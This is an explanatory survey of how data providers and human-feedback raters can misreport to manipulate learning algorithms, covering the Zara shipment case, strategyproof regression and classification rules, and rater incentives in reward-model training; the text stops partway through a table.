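# Strategic manipulation of learning algorithms by the people who supply their data

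## Learners, data providers and what a provider can gain

A learning algorithm, or learner, fits a model to data reported by people or firms, called data providers. Strategic manipulation happens when a provider reports something false in order to change what the algorithm learns. Many providers have no interest in how the model turns out, but others have an outside stake, meaning that they gain from the trained model's behaviour, apart from any pay for the data. Examples are a homeowner whose tax bill depends on a valuation model and a person who rates a chatbot's answers and wants those answers to reflect their politics. A provider with an outside stake may do better by misreporting than by telling the truth.

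Research on this problem combines machine learning with mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they privately know. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, added incentives to a general account of regression, the task of learning to predict a number from examples. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, noted that people may manipulate their data or feedback whenever they have a stake in the model it helps to train.

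### Shipment requests at Zara

Much of this literature uses Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, as its example. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007), based on work with the firm, describes how Zara used to stock its shops. Each week, store managers received a list of the articles available in the central warehouse, but not the total quantity of each. They then requested a quantity of every article in every size, and according to MIT News there was no upper limit. Warehouse staff adjusted the requests, mostly downwards, to fit the stock.

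Zara rewarded managers mainly for the sales of their own stores, which gave them a reason to request more than they could sell. Suppose the warehouse holds 60 jackets, two stores could each sell 40, and staff cut all requests by the same proportion. If both managers ask for 40, each store gets 30. If one manager asks for 80, that store gets 40 and the other gets 20. Caro and Gallien thought that managers behaved this way, particularly when they suspected a top seller would run short.

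Zara introduced a learner when it redesigned the process. Under the new system, a regression forecasts each store's demand from past sales and the managers' requests, and an optimisation program then chooses the shipments that maximise predicted sales across the chain. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* (Caro and colleagues, 2010) estimates from a controlled field experiment that the new process raised sales by 3–4 percent. But the forecasts still relied partly on the managers' requests, and the managers' pay still depended largely on sales. Dekel and colleagues quote a passage from the 2010 paper suggesting that Zara might in time also reward managers for accurate forecasts.

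This case has all the parts of the general problem. The store manager is the data provider, the amount the store could really sell is the manager's private truth, and the manager's request is the report. The regression is the fitting rule, which turns reports and other data into a model. The model's forecasts guide shipments, and the manager's payoff depends on those shipments.

The Zara case is weaker evidence than later citations suggest. Caro and Gallien introduced the over-requesting with the words "we believe", as did the 2010 account. By 2018, *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, by Chen, Podimata and colleagues, referred to "ample evidence" that many managers had done it, and Huang and colleagues report the inflation as fact. The behaviour that Caro and Gallien described also occurred under the old process, in which the requests went to warehouse staff rather than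 into a fitted model. The case therefore provides a clear motive and a credible account from researchers who knew the firm well, but no measurement of people lying to a learner.

A private truth can also be a matter of taste. The other example in Dekel and colleagues, a hypothetical one, is a search company that pays people to score how well web pages answer queries, and then trains its ranking on the scores. For the query "Jaguar", most search engines put the car maker first. A rater who loves animals might score the car maker's site lower than they think it deserves, so that pages about the cat move up, and a car enthusiast might do the opposite. In the Zara example, later sales give at least some evidence of a store's true demand, but nobody can look up the correct score for a web page. Dekel and colleagues therefore give each provider a personal version of the right answer, so a rater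 with unusual tastes is not making a mistake. Each provider also has personal weights for how much each query matters, and the learner aims for the lowest average error across all these points of view.

### Error, carelessness, strategy and sabotage

A lot of bad data isn't strategic. A Zara manager could misjudge what would sell; SupplyChainBrain's *Combining Art With Science, Zara Competes With 'Fast Fashion'* called the old requests a "decidedly unscientific view" of the matter. If such errors fall both above and below the true value, more data reduces their effect.

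Carelessness is harder to average away, because careless reports can share a pattern. Caro and Gallien point out that a manager had to run a team of several dozen sales associates, with high turnover, as well as fill in the weekly requests. A hurried manager might resend last week's numbers, and a hurried rater might always click the answer on the left. Neither is trying to influence the model, and more time, better pay or some checking might help.

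Strategic providers misreport in whichever direction serves their interests, and those who only want the gain will stop once misreporting no longer brings one. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data by an attacker who may have no preference of their own to report, such as a competitor who wants the forecasts to fail. Changing the fitting rule so that honest reporting serves providers best does not deter an attacker whose goal is damage.

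Chen and colleagues place strategic behaviour between random noise and sabotage. They argue that treating the provider as a saboteur is often too pessimistic and generally leads to negative results, whereas a provider with ordinary interests will supply clean data if the incentives are right. This advantage holds only if the designer of the rule has understood what the provider wants.

It is seldom possible to tell from a single report what caused it. A manager who requests 80 jackets for a store that could sell 40 might be optimistic, hasty or strategic. A pattern across requests can point to strategy. Caro and Gallien describe managers inflating their requests more when they expected a shortage, as strategic managers would. But optimism about popular articles could produce a similar pattern, so telling the two apart would need careful measurement.

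### Changing the model or getting past it

People also game models that are already in place. For example, if a lender uses a fitted classifier to approve loans, an applicant who learns which features count can rearrange their finances to look safer. The applicant may then get the loan, while the classifier stays the same. Computer scientists call the study of this problem strategic classification. Chen and colleagues describe its 2016 formulation by Hardt and colleagues as a one-shot Stackelberg game, in which the learner first commits to a classifier and the people being classified then respond to it.

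In the research on misreporting, the features are usually public and the provider controls the label, the value the model has to predict. A false label changes the fitted model and therefore its predictions for other people too. The loan applicant, by contrast, changes only their own inputs and result.

The Zara case falls on both sides of this line, although papers on false labels use it as an example. The managers' requests go into the forecasts alongside past sales, so an inflated request could raise this week's forecast through a model that Zara has already fitted. If the firm later refits the model on a history that includes the inflated requests, the model changes too. If managers generally ask for twice what they can sell, a regression of sales on requests will halve every request. A manager who asks for the true amount will then receive too little stock, even if nobody else means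 any harm.

### Strategyproof rules

A fitting rule is strategyproof if no provider can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $t_i$ for the truth that provider $i$ holds, $r_i$ for any other report that $i$ could make, and $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else. Let $M$ be the fitting rule, so that $M(t_i, r_{-i})$ is the model that results when $i$ is honest, and let $u_i$ measure how much $i$ benefits from a model, given the truth $t_i$. The rule is strategyproof if

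$$u_i\big(M(t_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\geq\; u_i\big(M(r_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

for every provider, every truth, every misreport and every combination of the others' reports. The last of these makes the condition demanding. A provider facing such a rule has no need to guess what the others will do, because honesty is a best choice even if all the others lie. Group strategyproofness extends the protection to coalitions: no set of providers can coordinate false reports so that some of them gain and none of them loses.

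Dekel and colleagues argue that manipulation matters for reasons beyond fairness to honest providers. The usual guarantees in machine learning connect a sample to the population it came from. If many providers misreport at once, the sample no longer represents what they believe. A model can then fit the sample and predict further false reports well, but still be wrong about the providers' true beliefs.

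A strategyproof rule need not be accurate. As Huang and colleagues observe, a rule that ignores every report and always returns the same model is strategyproof. It is therefore useful to measure how much accuracy a strategyproof rule loses compared with the best rule on honest data, a loss known as the price of strategyproofness. The median is strategyproof for estimating a single number, but ordinary least squares, the most common way to fit a line, is not.

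Whether a rule keeps providers honest also depends on $u_i$. Work on regression usually assumes that each provider wants the prediction for their own case to be as close as possible to their true value, so overshooting is as bad for them as undershooting. This assumption fits a store manager who has to pay for unsold stock. A manager who earns from sales and doesn't pay for leftovers would be happy with a forecast well above true demand, so a rule that keeps the first manager honest might fail with the second.

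The inequality is also weak because it allows ties. Under any rule, a provider with no outside stake gains nothing by lying or by taking care. Strategyproofness removes a reason to misreport but does not encourage providers to think hard about their answers.

### How human feedback trains a language model

Chatbot training uses raters much like those in the search example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a chapter on RLHF, with sections on whose preferences count and on mechanism design for feedback.

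1. A language model produces two outputs for the same prompt, for instance two answers to a medical question.
2. A rater reads both and chooses the better one. The developer collects many such choices from many raters.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score, so that the outputs raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
4. The developer trains the language model further so that its outputs score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting behaviour. The result is the policy, the trained model seen as a rule for choosing outputs.

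The third step needs an assumption that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs $A$ and $B$ have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that $A$ is chosen. A gap of 1 in favour of $A$ gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the choices, typically under the same assumption.

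The formula treats disagreement and error alike. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose $A$. The fitted gap is about 1 whether the 100 raters hold firm and opposed views or all mildly prefer $A$ and some of them slip. It is also about 1 if some of the other 27 are lying. The choices on this one pair cannot show which case holds.

For a rater, the private truth is which output they really prefer, the report is the choice they submit, and the payoff depends on how the finished policy behaves. The reward model also scores outputs that nobody rated, so one choice can affect answers to prompts the rater never saw. This can give the rater a reason to misreport. They would have no such reason in a single comparison between two outputs, because choosing the one they prefer already pushes the model their way.

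### When a false report pays

A provider can gain from manipulation only if they have a stake in the model, some idea of how the learner uses reports, and enough influence to change the model.

A provider's stake in a model has to come from what the model later does. The Zara manager has such a stake through sales, and so does a rater who wants the public to hear one side of a political argument. Payment for the data does not create this stake by itself. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison and never uses the chatbot again has little reason to steer it, though perhaps some reason to rush.

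Providers can manipulate a learner with little knowledge of how it works. Zara's managers did not see the warehouse totals, but they needed only to suspect a shortage and realise that asking for more tended to bring more. Keeping the fitting rule secret therefore gives limited protection when it is obvious which way a change in the data will move the result. It gives none when the law requires a firm to disclose its rule or when providers work the rule out by trial and error.

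A provider's influence depends on which output the provider is trying to change. One store among 1,500 can hardly shift a chain-wide regression, but its manager cares only about the forecast for that store, and the manager's own request may have a large effect on it. Raters, by contrast, usually share a single policy trained on many people's choices. In the example of 100 raters and one pair of outputs, a single rater who switches from $A$ to $B$ lowers the fitted gap from about 0.99 to 0.94. If ten switch together, it falls to 0.53. Each choice has far more effect when only two or three people rate a given pair.

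## How one false number changes a fitted model

Suppose three people tell a learner how many hours a day it should heat their building. Ann wants 2 hours, Ben wants 4 and Cal wants 9, and each is happier the closer the result comes to their own number. The learner returns the mean of the reports. If all three are honest, the heating runs for 5 hours, which leaves Cal 4 hours short. Adding 3 to his report raises the mean by 1, so he needs to add 12. He reports 21, and the mean of 2, 4 and 21 is 9.

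Ann's error, the distance from her preferred number, grows from 3 hours to 7, and Ben's grows from 1 hour to 5. The sum of the three squared errors rises from 26 to 74.

If the learner returns the median instead, the result is 4, and Cal's report of 21 doesn't change it because his report was already the highest. He could move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would lower it. Similarly, Ann could only raise it, and Ben already has the result he wants. The median is slightly less accurate than the mean, with squared errors that sum to 29 rather than 26. But if Ben wanted as much heating as possible, like a store manager who doesn't pay for leftovers, he could raise the median to 9 by reporting 9.

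### When everyone lies

Ann and Ben can also lie to shift the mean. Suppose the learner accepts only reports from 0 to 10, and each person in turn adjusts their report to suit themselves. Cal raises his to 10, which brings the mean to 5.33. Ann lowers hers to 0, and the mean falls to 4.67. That is still too high for Ben, so he cuts his report to 2, and the mean becomes 4. Now nobody can do better by changing only their own report. Ann would like less heating but can't report less than 0, Cal would like more but can't report more than 10, and Ben has the 4 hours he wants. Economists call such a set of reports a Nash equilibrium. Cal is worse off in it than if everyone had been honest.

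The result of all this lying, 4, is also the median of the true values, which is not a coincidence. In 1980, Hervé Moulin showed which rules for choosing a single number are strategyproof when people have preferences like these. Every such rule that treats all $n$ people alike takes the median of their $n$ reports and $n+1$ fixed numbers, which later authors call phantoms. The phantoms act like reports that never change, so adding them gives nobody a new reason to lie. The designer's choice of phantoms determines the rule. For example, with three people, three phantoms at 0 and one at 10, the median is always the lowest report.

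The equilibrium of the mean is the median of the true values and a set of evenly spaced phantoms. For three people who can report anything from 0 to 10, the phantoms are 0, 3⅓, 6⅔ and 10, the means that result when none, one, two or all of them report 10 and the rest report 0. If the true values are 2, 4 and 9, the median of the seven numbers is 4, so the equilibrium mean is 4.

To see why this works in general, let $m$ be the median of the true values and the phantoms, and assume there are no ties. Suppose $k$ people have true values above $m$. In equilibrium they all report 10, and everyone with a true value below $m$ reports 0. Exactly $n$ of the $2n+1$ numbers lie above $m$, so $n-k$ of those must be phantoms. If $m$ is itself a phantom, it must be $10k/n$, which is the mean of these reports. If $m$ is someone's true value, it lies between $10k/n$ and $10(k+1)/n$, and that person can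 bring the mean to exactly $m$ with a report between 0 and 10, as Ben does by reporting 2.

The equilibrium doesn't always match the ordinary median. If Ben wanted only 1 hour, he and Ann would both report 0, Cal would report 10, and the mean would be 3⅓. The ordinary median of 1, 2 and 9 is 2.

*The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) credits Renault and Trannoy with the result for the mean and extends it to regression. It covers learners that raise the size of each error to some power above 1 and minimise the sum, with or without a convex penalty on the coefficients. Least squares uses power 2 and no penalty. Reports must stay within fixed limits, and any number of providers may be honest.

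Hossain and Shah prove that an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria lead to the same fitted model, even if the reports differ. In equilibrium, each strategic provider either gets exactly the prediction they want or is already reporting the highest or lowest number allowed. They also prove that some strategyproof rule would return the same model from honest data. A learner could therefore ask for the truth, compute the equilibrium model, and return it, and nobody would gain by lying. When the learner estimates a single number, this result can be computed directly from the phantoms, but no formula is known for regression. In their experiments, Hossain and Shah found the equilibrium by having simulated providers take turns adjusting their reports, although they also construct cases in which this process never finishes.

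The equilibrium can fit people's true preferences much worse than a fit to honest reports would. Suppose Ann wants 6⅔ hours while Ben and Cal want the full 10. If Ann reports 0, the mean drops from 8.9 to 6⅔, and Ben and Cal can't raise it again because they are already reporting 10. The sum of squared errors is then three times the honest minimum, even though only Ann lies. With $n$ people, the same construction makes it $n$ times the honest minimum.

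For regression, Hossain and Shah show that the ratio of the squared error in equilibrium to the honest minimum has no upper limit. In their example, four people have positions between 0 and 1, two of them close together near the middle. In equilibrium, one of these two reports 1 and the other reports 0, which tilts the fitted line for the people at the ends. The squared error is 101 times the honest minimum when the middle two are 0.1 apart, and 401 times when they are 0.05 apart. But the ratio is so large mainly because an honest fit would have been almost perfect. At a gap of 0.1, the equilibrium line is off by only about 0.05 for the people at the ends, where reports can range from 0 to 1.

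### Leverage

Least squares extends the mean to lines, and people can manipulate it in the same way. Suppose each floor of the building now has its own heating hours, but the learner has to make them a straight-line function of the floor number. Ann lives on the ground floor (0), Ben on floor 1 and Cal on floor 2. With honest reports, least squares gives them 1.5, 5 and 8.5 hours.

If $X$ is the table of features, with one row per person, then the predictions $\hat{y}$ depend on the reports $r$ through

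$$\hat{y} = Hr, \qquad H = X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ is how much person $i$'s prediction changes when person $j$'s report goes up by 1. The diagonal entry $h_i = H_{ii}$ is person $i$'s leverage, the effect of their report on their own prediction. Leverage depends only on the features, and the leverages of all providers add up to the number of coefficients.

A provider who wants to close a gap between the truth $t_i$ and the honest prediction $\hat{y}_i$ has to change their report by the gap divided by their leverage:

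$$r_i = t_i + \frac{t_i - \hat{y}_i}{h_i}.$$

For the mean of three reports, each person's leverage is ⅓, so Cal had to add 12 to his report to close a gap of 4. On the line, Ann and Cal have leverage ⅚ and Ben has ⅓. Cal's prediction is half an hour too low, so he needs to add only 0.6 and reports 9.6. Ben's is an hour too high, so he has to subtract 3 and reports 1. Cal's lie also raises Ben's prediction from 5 to 5.2 and lowers Ann's from 1.5 to 1.4, which moves both predictions further from what Ben and Ann want.

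Leverage is highest for people with unusual features, so they can change their own predictions with the smallest lies, which are the hardest to spot. In a regression with 1,500 providers and ten coefficients, the average leverage is 1/150, and a provider with average leverage would have to exaggerate by 150 times the change they wanted in their prediction. Limits on what people may report would prevent most exaggerations that large. They would not stop a provider whose features resemble nobody else's, because that provider's leverage can be close to 1.

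A provider needs to know everyone else's reports to calculate the exact lie. But a provider who only suspects that the prediction will be too low can still gain by exaggerating slightly, as at Zara.

### Fitting by absolute error

The median is the number that minimises the sum of absolute errors. For Ann, Ben and Cal that sum is 7 at the median and 8 at the mean. Dekel and colleagues proved that the median's protection extends to regression. If each person supplies one point and the set of allowed models is convex, then minimising the sum of absolute errors is group strategyproof. Convex means that any blend of two allowed models is also allowed, which is true of straight lines.

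Under squared error, a report pulls harder on the fit the further it is from the prediction, so a provider can gain influence by exaggerating. Under absolute error, every report above the prediction pulls upwards with the same force, so a provider whose true value is already above the prediction gains nothing by reporting a higher one.

To prove this, suppose that Cal's true value lies above the model's prediction for him when he reports honestly, and that a lie produces a different fit that is at least as good for him.

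1. Replace his lie with the prediction that it led to. This leaves the new fit unchanged.
2. Blend a very small part of the new fit into the honest one. Over this small step, Cal's true value and his lie are both on the same side of his prediction. Swapping one for the other therefore changes the total error by the same amount at the honest fit as at the blend.
3. The honest fit had the lowest total error on the honest data. By step 2, it also does at least as well as the blend on the false data.
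4. Absolute error is convex, so the blend's total error can't exceed the weighted average of the totals for the two fits. If the honest fit is no worse than the blend, it is no worse than the new fit either, and the two must tie on the false data.
5. A suitable fixed rule for breaking ties then returns the same fit in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that the lie changed something.

Nearly the same proof shows that if a coalition's lies change the fit, at least one of the liars ends up worse off.

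If only Ann and Cal report, with 2 and 9, every number from 2 to 9 gives the same total absolute error, so the method needs a rule for breaking ties. Textbooks usually take the midpoint as the median of an even number of values, but here the midpoint is the mean, which would again give Ann and Cal a reason to lie. Dekel and colleagues instead choose the smallest of the tied models by a fixed measure of size, which here gives 2.

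Under most other measures of error, someone can gain by lying. Dekel and colleagues prove that this happens for some set of true values, except in trivial cases, under squared error or any other convex measure that grows faster than every straight line. It can also happen under a measure that grows more slowly. They give the example of four people with true values 1, 2, 4 and 6 and a learner that minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors. With honest reports the result is 2. If the person with 6 reports 4, the two matching reports outweigh the others and the result rises to 4, which is closer to that person's true value.

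Chen and colleagues showed that minimising absolute error remains group strategyproof if the learner adds a convex penalty or gives providers different weights, as long as the weights depend only on public features. For a single number, the right penalties reproduce all of Moulin's medians. Quantile regression modifies absolute error by penalising errors above and below the prediction at different rates, which is useful when a shortage costs more than a surplus. It is strategyproof for a single number, but Chen and colleagues found a counterexample in higher dimensions. They also corrected an earlier claim by Perote and Perote-Peña about strategyproof lines and recovered a family of rules that set the median error to zero within chosen groups of points. Perote and colleagues had compared one of these rules with least squares in a laboratory in 2015.

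Minimizing absolute error can also leave someone with no influence on the fit. For the three floors, the line passes through Ann's and Cal's reports and assigns Ben 5.5 hours, 1.5 more than he wants. Ben has no reason to lie, but only because nothing he reports can change that line.

### People who supply several points

These guarantees depend on each person supplying a single point. Dekel and colleagues use the simplest model, a constant, to show how they fail otherwise. Suppose one rater believes that three web pages deserve scores of 1, 1 and 0, and another believes that three other pages deserve 0, 0 and 1. The learner minimises absolute error, so it returns whichever score is more common. Each score appears three times, and the tie-break selects 0, which is wrong for two of the first rater's three pages. If that rater instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the learner returns 1, which is wrong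 for only one of those pages.

The lie works because the rater accepts a worse result on the one page the learner was getting right to get better results on the other two. With only one page, the rater would have had nothing to trade. Raters who judge many outputs of a language model can make the same kind of trade.

Dekel and colleagues propose a fix they call project-and-fit. The learner finds the model that best fits each person's own data, replaces that person's reports with the model's predictions, and then fits one model to everyone's replaced data. In the example, the learner itself changes the first rater's scores to 1, 1 and 1, so the rater has no need to lie. The procedure is group strategyproof when the model is a constant or a line through the origin with one feature. Its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum, and no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee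 a smaller multiple.

The repair fails when the line has both a slope and an intercept. In Dekel and colleagues' counterexample, one person has the points (0, 0) and (4, 1), and another has (1, 1) and (2, 0). Each person's data already lie on a line, so the first two steps change nothing. The combined fit is $y = x/4$, which gives the second person an average error of 0.625. If they report (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the fit becomes the flat line $y = 1$ and their average error falls to 0.5.

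Dekel and colleagues conjecture that for models with two or more features and at least three points per person, the only strategyproof rules that can return every model are dictatorships, which use only one person's data. A dictatorship's error can be arbitrarily many times the minimum. Such rules are therefore a poor basis for a model with many parameters, and the same difficulty applies to proposals that take medians over a reward model's parameters.

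### The price of strategyproofness

Even with one point per person, minimizing absolute error can give a poor fit by the usual standard of squared error. Suppose a learner values property at a fixed price per unit of floor area. Eleven owners each have a flat of size 1 that they believe is worth 1, and another owner has a building of size 10 that they believe is worth 20. Least squares sets a price of 1.90 per unit, and its squared errors sum to 9.9. Minimizing absolute error sets a price of 1, because the flats' total size of 11 exceeds the building's size of 10. This price values the building at 10 instead of 20, for a squared error of 100, about ten times the minimum.

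Until recently nobody knew how much of this loss was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues had proved that every strategyproof rule has, in the worst case, at least twice the squared error of least squares on honest data. The best known guarantee for a deterministic rule was $n$ times that error, where $n$ is the number of people. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues gave a group strategyproof rule that guarantees at most $d+1$ times the minimum error, where $d$ is the number of coefficients, and proved that no strategyproof rule can have a better guarantee that depends only on $d$.

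Their rule minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, with each person's error multiplied by the square root of their leverage:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^n \sqrt{h_i}\,\big|r_i - x_i^{\top}\beta\big|.$$

Here $x_i$ denotes person $i$'s features and $\beta$ the coefficients. In the property example, the building's error now counts ten times as much as a flat's. The fitted price becomes 2, each flat is off by 1, and the squared errors sum to 11, only 11 percent above the minimum. When the model is a single number, all the leverages are equal, so the rule is the median, and its squared errors sum to at most twice the minimum.

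The weights depend only on public features, so the rule is group strategyproof by the result of Chen and colleagues. The error bound assumes honest reports. Let $e^*$ be the vector of errors under least squares and $\hat e$ the vector under the new rule, which minimises $W(e)=\sum_i \sqrt{h_i}\,|e_i|$. The squared length $\|e^*\|^2$ is the smallest possible sum of squared errors.

1. Split $\hat e$ into two perpendicular parts. One part, $H\hat e$, lies in the directions in which a change of coefficients can move the predictions. The other part is out of reach of the coefficients, so it is the same for every model, and its squared length is at most $\|e^*\|^2$.
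2. An error of 1 for person $i$ alone contributes a vector of length $\sqrt{h_i}$ to the first part. Adding up over everyone gives $\|H\hat e\| \le W(\hat e)$.
3. The new rule chooses the model with the smallest $W$, so $W(\hat e) \le W(e^*)$.
4. The leverages add up to $d$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $W(e^*) \le \sqrt{d}\,\|e^*\|$.

Steps 2 to 4 show that the squared length of the first part is at most $d\,\|e^*\|^2$. Adding the part from step 1 gives

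$$\|\hat e\|^2 \;\le\; (d+1)\,\|e^*\|^2.$$

Huang and colleagues disclose that they proposed the weighting and that GPT derived the $d+1$ guarantee. The argument is short enough for a reader to check.

With 1,500 providers and ten coefficients, the guarantee improves from 1,500 times the minimum squared error to 11 times. This is still weak, since a model with that much error would be useless for many purposes. But to show that no better guarantee is possible, Huang and colleagues use a case with only $d+1$ people, one more than the number of coefficients. Most regressions have many more people, and the loss may then be much smaller, as it was in the property example.

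### Randomising the rule

A learner can sometimes do better by making part of the outcome random, but picking at random from a set of strategyproof rules doesn't improve the worst case. Huang and colleagues therefore consider a weaker condition, that no provider can reduce their expected error by lying.

An earlier rule by Feldman and Wilf chooses a single number by coin toss. Heads gives the mean of the reports, and tails gives one person's report, chosen at random. Suppose Cal adds 12 to his report again. If the coin lands heads, he gets exactly 9 hours and his error falls by 4. If it lands tails, there is a one in three chance that the learner picks his report and runs the heating for 21 hours, 12 more than he wants. On average, the lie reduces his error by 2 hours through heads and increases it by 2 through tails, so he gains nothing by lying.

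The expected squared error of this rule is always 1.5 times the minimum, while the median's can be twice the minimum in the worst case. For Ann, Ben and Cal, though, the rule does worse than the median, with an expected squared error of 39 against 29.

Huang and colleagues extend this idea to regression. Their learner selects about half as many people as there are coefficients, favouring combinations of people with different features. Among the models that fit the selected people's reports exactly, it chooses the one with the lowest total squared error for everyone. Lying hurts a selected provider because the model matches whatever they report. A provider who isn't selected still influences the model and might gain by lying. Selecting this number of people makes the two effects cancel out. In the worst case, the squared error is $2 - 1/(\lceil d/2\rceil + 1)$ times the lowest possible, where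 $d$ is the number of coefficients. This ratio is 1.5 for one or two coefficients, about 1.83 for ten, and always below 2.

All of this assumes that providers care about their average absolute error. If Cal instead wants to minimise his expected squared error, which gives large errors more weight, he can lower it from about 20.3 to 18.3 under the coin-toss rule by reporting 12 instead of 9. Huang and colleagues prove that if all providers have this goal, no lottery can improve on $d+1$. For every other power of the error, some lottery does better, but unlike with the deterministic rule, the designer has to know which power applies. The lotteries also require unrestricted coefficients, and Huang and colleagues leave nonlinear models as an open problem.

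### Yes-or-no labels

A person who can answer only yes or no can't exaggerate, but they can answer falsely about some items to change how the model treats others. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) describes a company that trains a spam filter on its managers' labels for the same 1,000 emails. The head of research thinks about 90 percent of the messages from Sales are unimportant, and might label all of them as spam. The head of Sales, expecting this, might label none of them as spam.

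Meir and colleagues show that when the learner has only two classifiers to choose from, the best deterministic strategyproof rule makes at most three times the minimum number of errors, and the best randomised rule at most twice. With more classifiers, deterministic rules can do very badly, but a random dictatorship still works if everyone labels the same items. The learner picks one person by a fixed lottery and uses the classifier that best fits that person's labels. Lying can only hurt the person picked, and a lie by anyone else doesn't change the result.

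If the learner picks a manager uniformly at random and uses the classifier that suits that manager best, it makes on average at most three times the minimum number of errors. Suppose the best classifier overall disagrees with manager $i$ on $e_i$ emails. The classifier that suits manager $i$ best disagrees with them on at most $e_i$, so the two classifiers differ on at most $2e_i$ emails. If the learner picks manager $i$, its classifier disagrees with another manager $j$ on at most $e_j + 2e_i$ emails, and averaging over all choices of $i$ and $j$ gives at most three times the minimum.

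Choosing the lottery more carefully lowers the factor to $3 - 2/n$ for $n$ managers. According to *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification*, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller factor when everyone labels the same items, because every such rule has to pick a dictator by a fixed lottery.

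## How a rater gains by misreporting preferences

A rater with an outside stake may gain by marking down a good output because it is the main rival to their favourite, or by overstating how strongly they prefer one output to another. Whether either lie works depends on how the developer combines the ratings and how the finished policy chooses among outputs.

### Burying a rival

Suppose five raters judge three answers to the same prompt. Three rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over A over C. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others across all voters. With three options, it gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for last. A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets 0, so A wins.

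Now the two raters who prefer B report B over C over A. A drops to 6 points, B stays at 7 and C rises to 2, so B wins.

If the raters compare pairs instead of ranking all three answers, the two liars each give only one false answer, choosing C over A. They still truthfully choose B over A and B over C. In the direct comparison, A beats B by three to two whether or not they lie.

Falsely ranking a rival answer last lowers its score more when there are more answers to rank. Suppose raters rank eleven answers, giving 10 points for first place, 9 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Nine raters put A first and B second, and a tenth prefers B, with A second. If all ten report honestly, A beats B by 99 points to 91. If the tenth rater moves A to last place, A falls to 90 and B wins, although nine of the ten raters prefer A.

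In the example with five raters, the three who prefer A could do the same by reporting A over C over B. A then wins again with 6 points, but C, which all five raters think is the worst answer, comes second with 5, ahead of B with 4.

### Why a pooled reward model follows Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pooled choices of many raters ranks outputs as a Borda election would. Developers of language models don't usually intend this. The choices are pooled in the sense that the learner sees which output won each comparison but not who chose it.

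Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who choose output $a$ over output $b$, and let $s_a$ be the score that the reward model gives to $a$. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b) \;=\; \sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}} \;+\; c\,s_a$$

for every output $a$. The left side adds up the wins of $a$, which is its Borda count on a different scale. The sum on the right adds up the wins that the scores predict. The last term comes from a small penalty on large scores, with $c$ positive, which keeps the scores finite when an output never wins. Adding ½ to both sides, as if $a$ had also tied with itself, turns the right side into the same increasing function of the score for every output. An output with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

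In the example with five raters, A wins 80 percent of its comparisons when everyone is honest, B wins 70 percent and C wins none. After the lie, A wins 60 percent, B still wins 70 percent and C wins 20 percent. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the false data, with a negligible penalty, gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's. The reward model then predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, although only 40 percent chose B over A.

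Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda count is the average, over raters, of its percentile in each rater's own ranking. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well-off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. The reward model learns to favor answers that omit the grant, although the few who need it would gain far more from reading about it than the others would lose. A poorer student cannot honestly express how much the grant matters to them by choosing between two answers. They can only widen the gap between the two in their ranking, by falsely reporting that other answers are better than the one that omits the grant.

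The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each output any score. Real reward models have to infer scores for outputs that nobody rated, so they can match Borda count only roughly. But in a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted scores followed Borda count closely. Half of the simulated raters thought the outputs at the top of a scale were excellent, and the other half thought they were worthless. These outputs had the highest average utility but got lower scores than some outputs that everyone thought were fairly good.

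The example also assumes that all pairs appear equally often. If the developer instead shows A and B together more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, the direct comparisons outweigh the false ones and A keeps the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to lie from voting theory, where Borda count has long been known to reward misreporting. They did not test this incentive on people, and their argument holds only if the policy produces the output with the highest score.

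### Overstating an opinion

Some training methods estimate a separate reward function for each rater and then combine them. This lets the learner account for how much each rater cares, but it also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a two-rater example using the Pessimistic Social Welfare method, which chooses the policy with the highest total estimated utility. The method uses cautious estimates when data are scarce, but the example assumes unlimited data.

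Each output has two features, such as technical detail and friendliness, and a rater's utility is a weighted sum of them. The first rater cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about friendliness, with weights (0, 1). A balanced answer has features (½, ½), and a technical answer has (¾, 0).

| | Balanced answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true utility | ½ | ¾ |
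| Second rater's true utility | ½ | 0 |
| Total when both are honest | 1 | ¾ |
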